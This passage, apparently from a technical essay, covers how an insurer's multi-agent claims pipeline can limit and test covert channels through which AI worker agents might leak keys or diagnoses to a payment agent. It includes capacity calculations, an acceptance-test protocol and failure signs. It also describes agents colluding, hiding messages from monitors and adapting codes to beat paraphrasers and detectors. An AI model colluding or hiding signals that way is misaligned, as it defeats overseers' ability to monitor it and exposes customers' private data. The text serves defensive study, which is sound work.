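The archive key meets the last condition because a batch can leak at most 17 of the key's 128 bits, but the diagnosis fails it because two bits are enough to reveal it.

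The diagnosis therefore needs separate protection. The insurer could give each sensitive claim to a new worker, delete that worker's memory afterwards, and have a person compare the one form it writes with the claim file before delivery. If the person misses one wrong form in 100, a worker's attempt to signal succeeds 1% of the time. This procedure is practical only when few claims are sensitive.

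### How the measures affect one another

Multiplying the separate gains of two measures can overstate their combined effect. With a free choice among 60 versions, 100 forms can carry 591 hidden bits. Sorting the forms cuts this to 147 bits, a factor of four. Allowing only one correct version per claim, without sorting, cuts it to 19 bits, a factor of 31. Multiplying the two factors would leave less than 5 bits per batch, and sending the key would take about 2,700 reports. A direct calculation gives up to 17 bits per batch, or about 750 reports.

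The difference arises because both measures remove some of the same information. When the order of the forms is known, one wrong form can be any of the 100 forms and show any of 59 wrong versions, which gives 5,900 possible signals. Sorting hides the form's position. But if the payment agent knows which forms the batch should contain, it can see which version is missing and which is surplus. That leaves 60 × 59 = 3,540 possible signals, so sorting only cuts the information in one wrong form from 12.5 bits to 11.8. The payment agent would learn much less without that knowledge, but a cautious designer assumes the agent has it.

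Multiplying the measures' separate effects can also underestimate the protection. A form with only two versions carries 5.9 times fewer bits than one with 60. Multiplying this by the factor of four from sorting suggests that a leak would need about 510 reports. With batches of 100, it would actually need 2,000, because sorting works best on messages with few possible versions.

One measure can also stop another from working. Dimgba and Williams's strict detector, for example, left their rewriter idle. To avoid this, the insurer's design runs the converter without waiting for an alarm.

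Allowing only one correct form for each claim also makes the monitor's work easier, because it only has to look for wrong forms. Pandey and colleagues prove that, with free text, a monitor can know the exact distribution of honest messages in every type of case and still miss a full private bit per message. A match with that distribution determines how much private information leaks only if, for each type of case, either that information or the honest message is fixed.

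Removing the workers' names, however, makes a colluding worker harder to detect. Suppose one colluding worker gets 10% of its forms wrong while the others stay at 1.4%. The day's 400 forms then contain about ten errors, but ten or more also occur on about 6% of days without collusion. With names, the monitor would see five errors among that worker's 50 forms, which an honest worker makes on fewer than one day in 1,000. The monitor therefore needs the sealed record of who sent what.

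The design leaves out random routing because it can spread a small secret to more agents. If the insurer had ten payment agents and a worker put the diagnosis in ten reports, random routing would send it to between six and seven of the agents on average, compared with one if the recipient were fixed.

### An acceptance test

US government security standards already include something similar. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces a National Institute of Standards and Technology control that calls for searching for covert channels and estimating their maximum bandwidth. None of the standard's baselines includes this control, not even the one for high-impact systems, so organisations must choose to add it. An extension in SPARTA's *SC-31(3)*, part of a security catalogue for space systems, calls for measurements in the system's operational environment.

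For the insurer, a test could work like this:

1. Build a copy of the pipeline with the same models, prompts, tools and batch size, and feed it invented claims.
2. Give the test workers a random 32-bit payload that has no use outside the test, and mark it so that investigators can recognise it in the logs.
3. Turn the defences off and confirm that a test collector can recover the payload.
4. Turn them on and send as many forms as the system permits during one key's lifetime, which is 100. This counts as one trial.
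5. Give the collector the code and everything the payment agent can observe. Record whether it recovers the whole payload and how many bits it gets right.
6. Repeat the trial with new payloads, new claims and empty memories.

The test payload is 32 bits because that is the maximum leak allowed. A test with a 128-bit payload that counted only complete recoveries would pass a system that leaks 100 bits, well over the limit.

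A test needs a run with the defences off, because otherwise a hidden code that never worked could make the system look secure. Dimgba and Williams confirmed that all 423 of their hidden payloads decoded correctly before they applied any defence. A test also needs to check whether the decoded bits are correct. In their test, one decoder still returned 946 bits after the messages were rewritten, but only 469 were correct, about what guessing would give.

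If the collector never recovers the payload in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its success rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If no hidden message is recovered in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the recovery rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. One recovery in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Pandey and colleagues use the same formula to show that their decoder is reliable. It made no errors in 8,192 rounds, so the upper limit on its error rate is below 0.04%.

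A limit of 1% is still compatible with ten leaked keys a year, because the insurer uses four keys a day, or 1,000 in 250 working days. Lowering the limit to one leaked key a year takes about 3,000 trials without a recovery. Even 300 trials use 30,000 forms, as many as the live system handles in 75 working days, so the copy has to run faster than real time. A shorter test on the live system can then check whether its timing adds a channel.

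The diagnosis needs a different criterion, because a random guess among four groups is right a quarter of the time. A collector that learns nothing would still get about 75 of 300 payloads right, and if it got exactly 75, its true accuracy could be as high as 29%. The tester should therefore report how far the collector's accuracy exceeds 25%. By the earlier calculation, the design will fail this test unless it includes the separate check for sensitive claims.

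### Senders that adapt

The test covers only the senders that took part. Fixed test senders use codes written in advance, whereas live agents may change theirs until one works. Dineen and colleagues found that paraphrasing disrupted codes agents had already developed. But when a paraphraser rewrote every message from the first round onward, all three pairs they tested still learned to communicate. That paraphraser would have looked effective in a test that used only fixed codes.

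The tester should also run pairs of agents that start without a code, keep their memories over many rounds, and learn after each round whether the receiver was right. Each series of rounds counts as one trial because the rounds depend on one another. Ghanem proposes a stronger opponent that knows how the detector works and changes its code after every round to lower the detector's score. Against this opponent, the tester reports the detection rate for each round instead of a single average. Some test agents should also be rewarded for colluding but not told to collude, since collusion on instruction may be easier to detect.

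Adaptive tests are also limited by the choices available to the sender. Dimgba and Williams's adaptive sender could only choose from a prepared list, and for 28 of the 48 replies that list contained just one synonym code. Because a sender with no alternatives can't adapt, a tester should report how many the sender had.

The insurer has to repeat the test whenever it changes a model, tool or prompt. In Dineen and colleagues' security task, the receiver's accuracy was 21.9%, no better than guessing, when Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, replaced Sol as the sender. An insurer that tested its pipeline with Luna and then switched to Sol could not rely on the earlier result.

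The test also can't show whether the live agents are colluding. A tester could pose as the payment agent to see whether a worker sends hidden information, but Schroeder de Witt notes that this stops working once agents can verify each other's identity.

### Signs of failure

Between tests, the operators should watch for these changes:

- **Unexplained choices.** Two reason codes fit a claim equally well, and a worker sometimes ignores the tie-breaking rule.
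- **Unexpected paths.** An agent opens a file or receives a message that the list of paths does not allow. Ogundoyin and Ikram record, for each disclosure, the channel, the time, and whether the recipient is one of the original agents or a later addition. The same fields would help the insurer find such paths.
- **More exceptions.** Referrals to human reviewers rise from 20 a day to 32. With no change in the claims, chance alone would produce a day like this less than 1% of the time.
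- **Clustered errors.** Wrong forms bunch together within one key's lifetime, even though the monthly average looks normal.
- **Decisions without a visible reason.** The payment agent acts on a fact that no form contained.

Each of these can have an innocent cause. A storm can produce many unusual claims, for example, and a new model can make different mistakes. Replacing the key and sending the affected claims to human reviewers is a reasonable response while someone investigates.

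### Two cheaper variants

For low-stakes work, such as small claims for delayed luggage, the insurer can skip the check on every form and the batches, so no claim has to wait. It keeps keys and medical records out of the workers' contexts, closes the side paths, uses the form, and runs one pooled test a month. Leaking any other 128-bit secret would still take at least 22 reports. Thirty trials without a recovery would show only that the success rate is below about 10%, which may be enough when a leak does little damage.

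When the agents belong to different organisations, as on a procurement platform, the operator can't control their prompts, memories or training, but it can restrict the platform. Ghanem notes that tools leave less room for hidden signals if they accept only structured inputs and convert them to canonical form. The operator can also assign stable identifiers, limit message rates and pool the logs.

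Raising the message count won't prevent bid-rigging, however, because the payloads are so small. Ghanem plans tests with one to three bits per round, and a single bid chosen from 20 price steps can carry more than that. The operator should hold all bids until the deadline and publish only the winning price, since a full list of bids would let the bidders signal their plans for the next round. The operator can run the acceptance test with its own agents, but a pass would cover only the platform, not the bidders' models.
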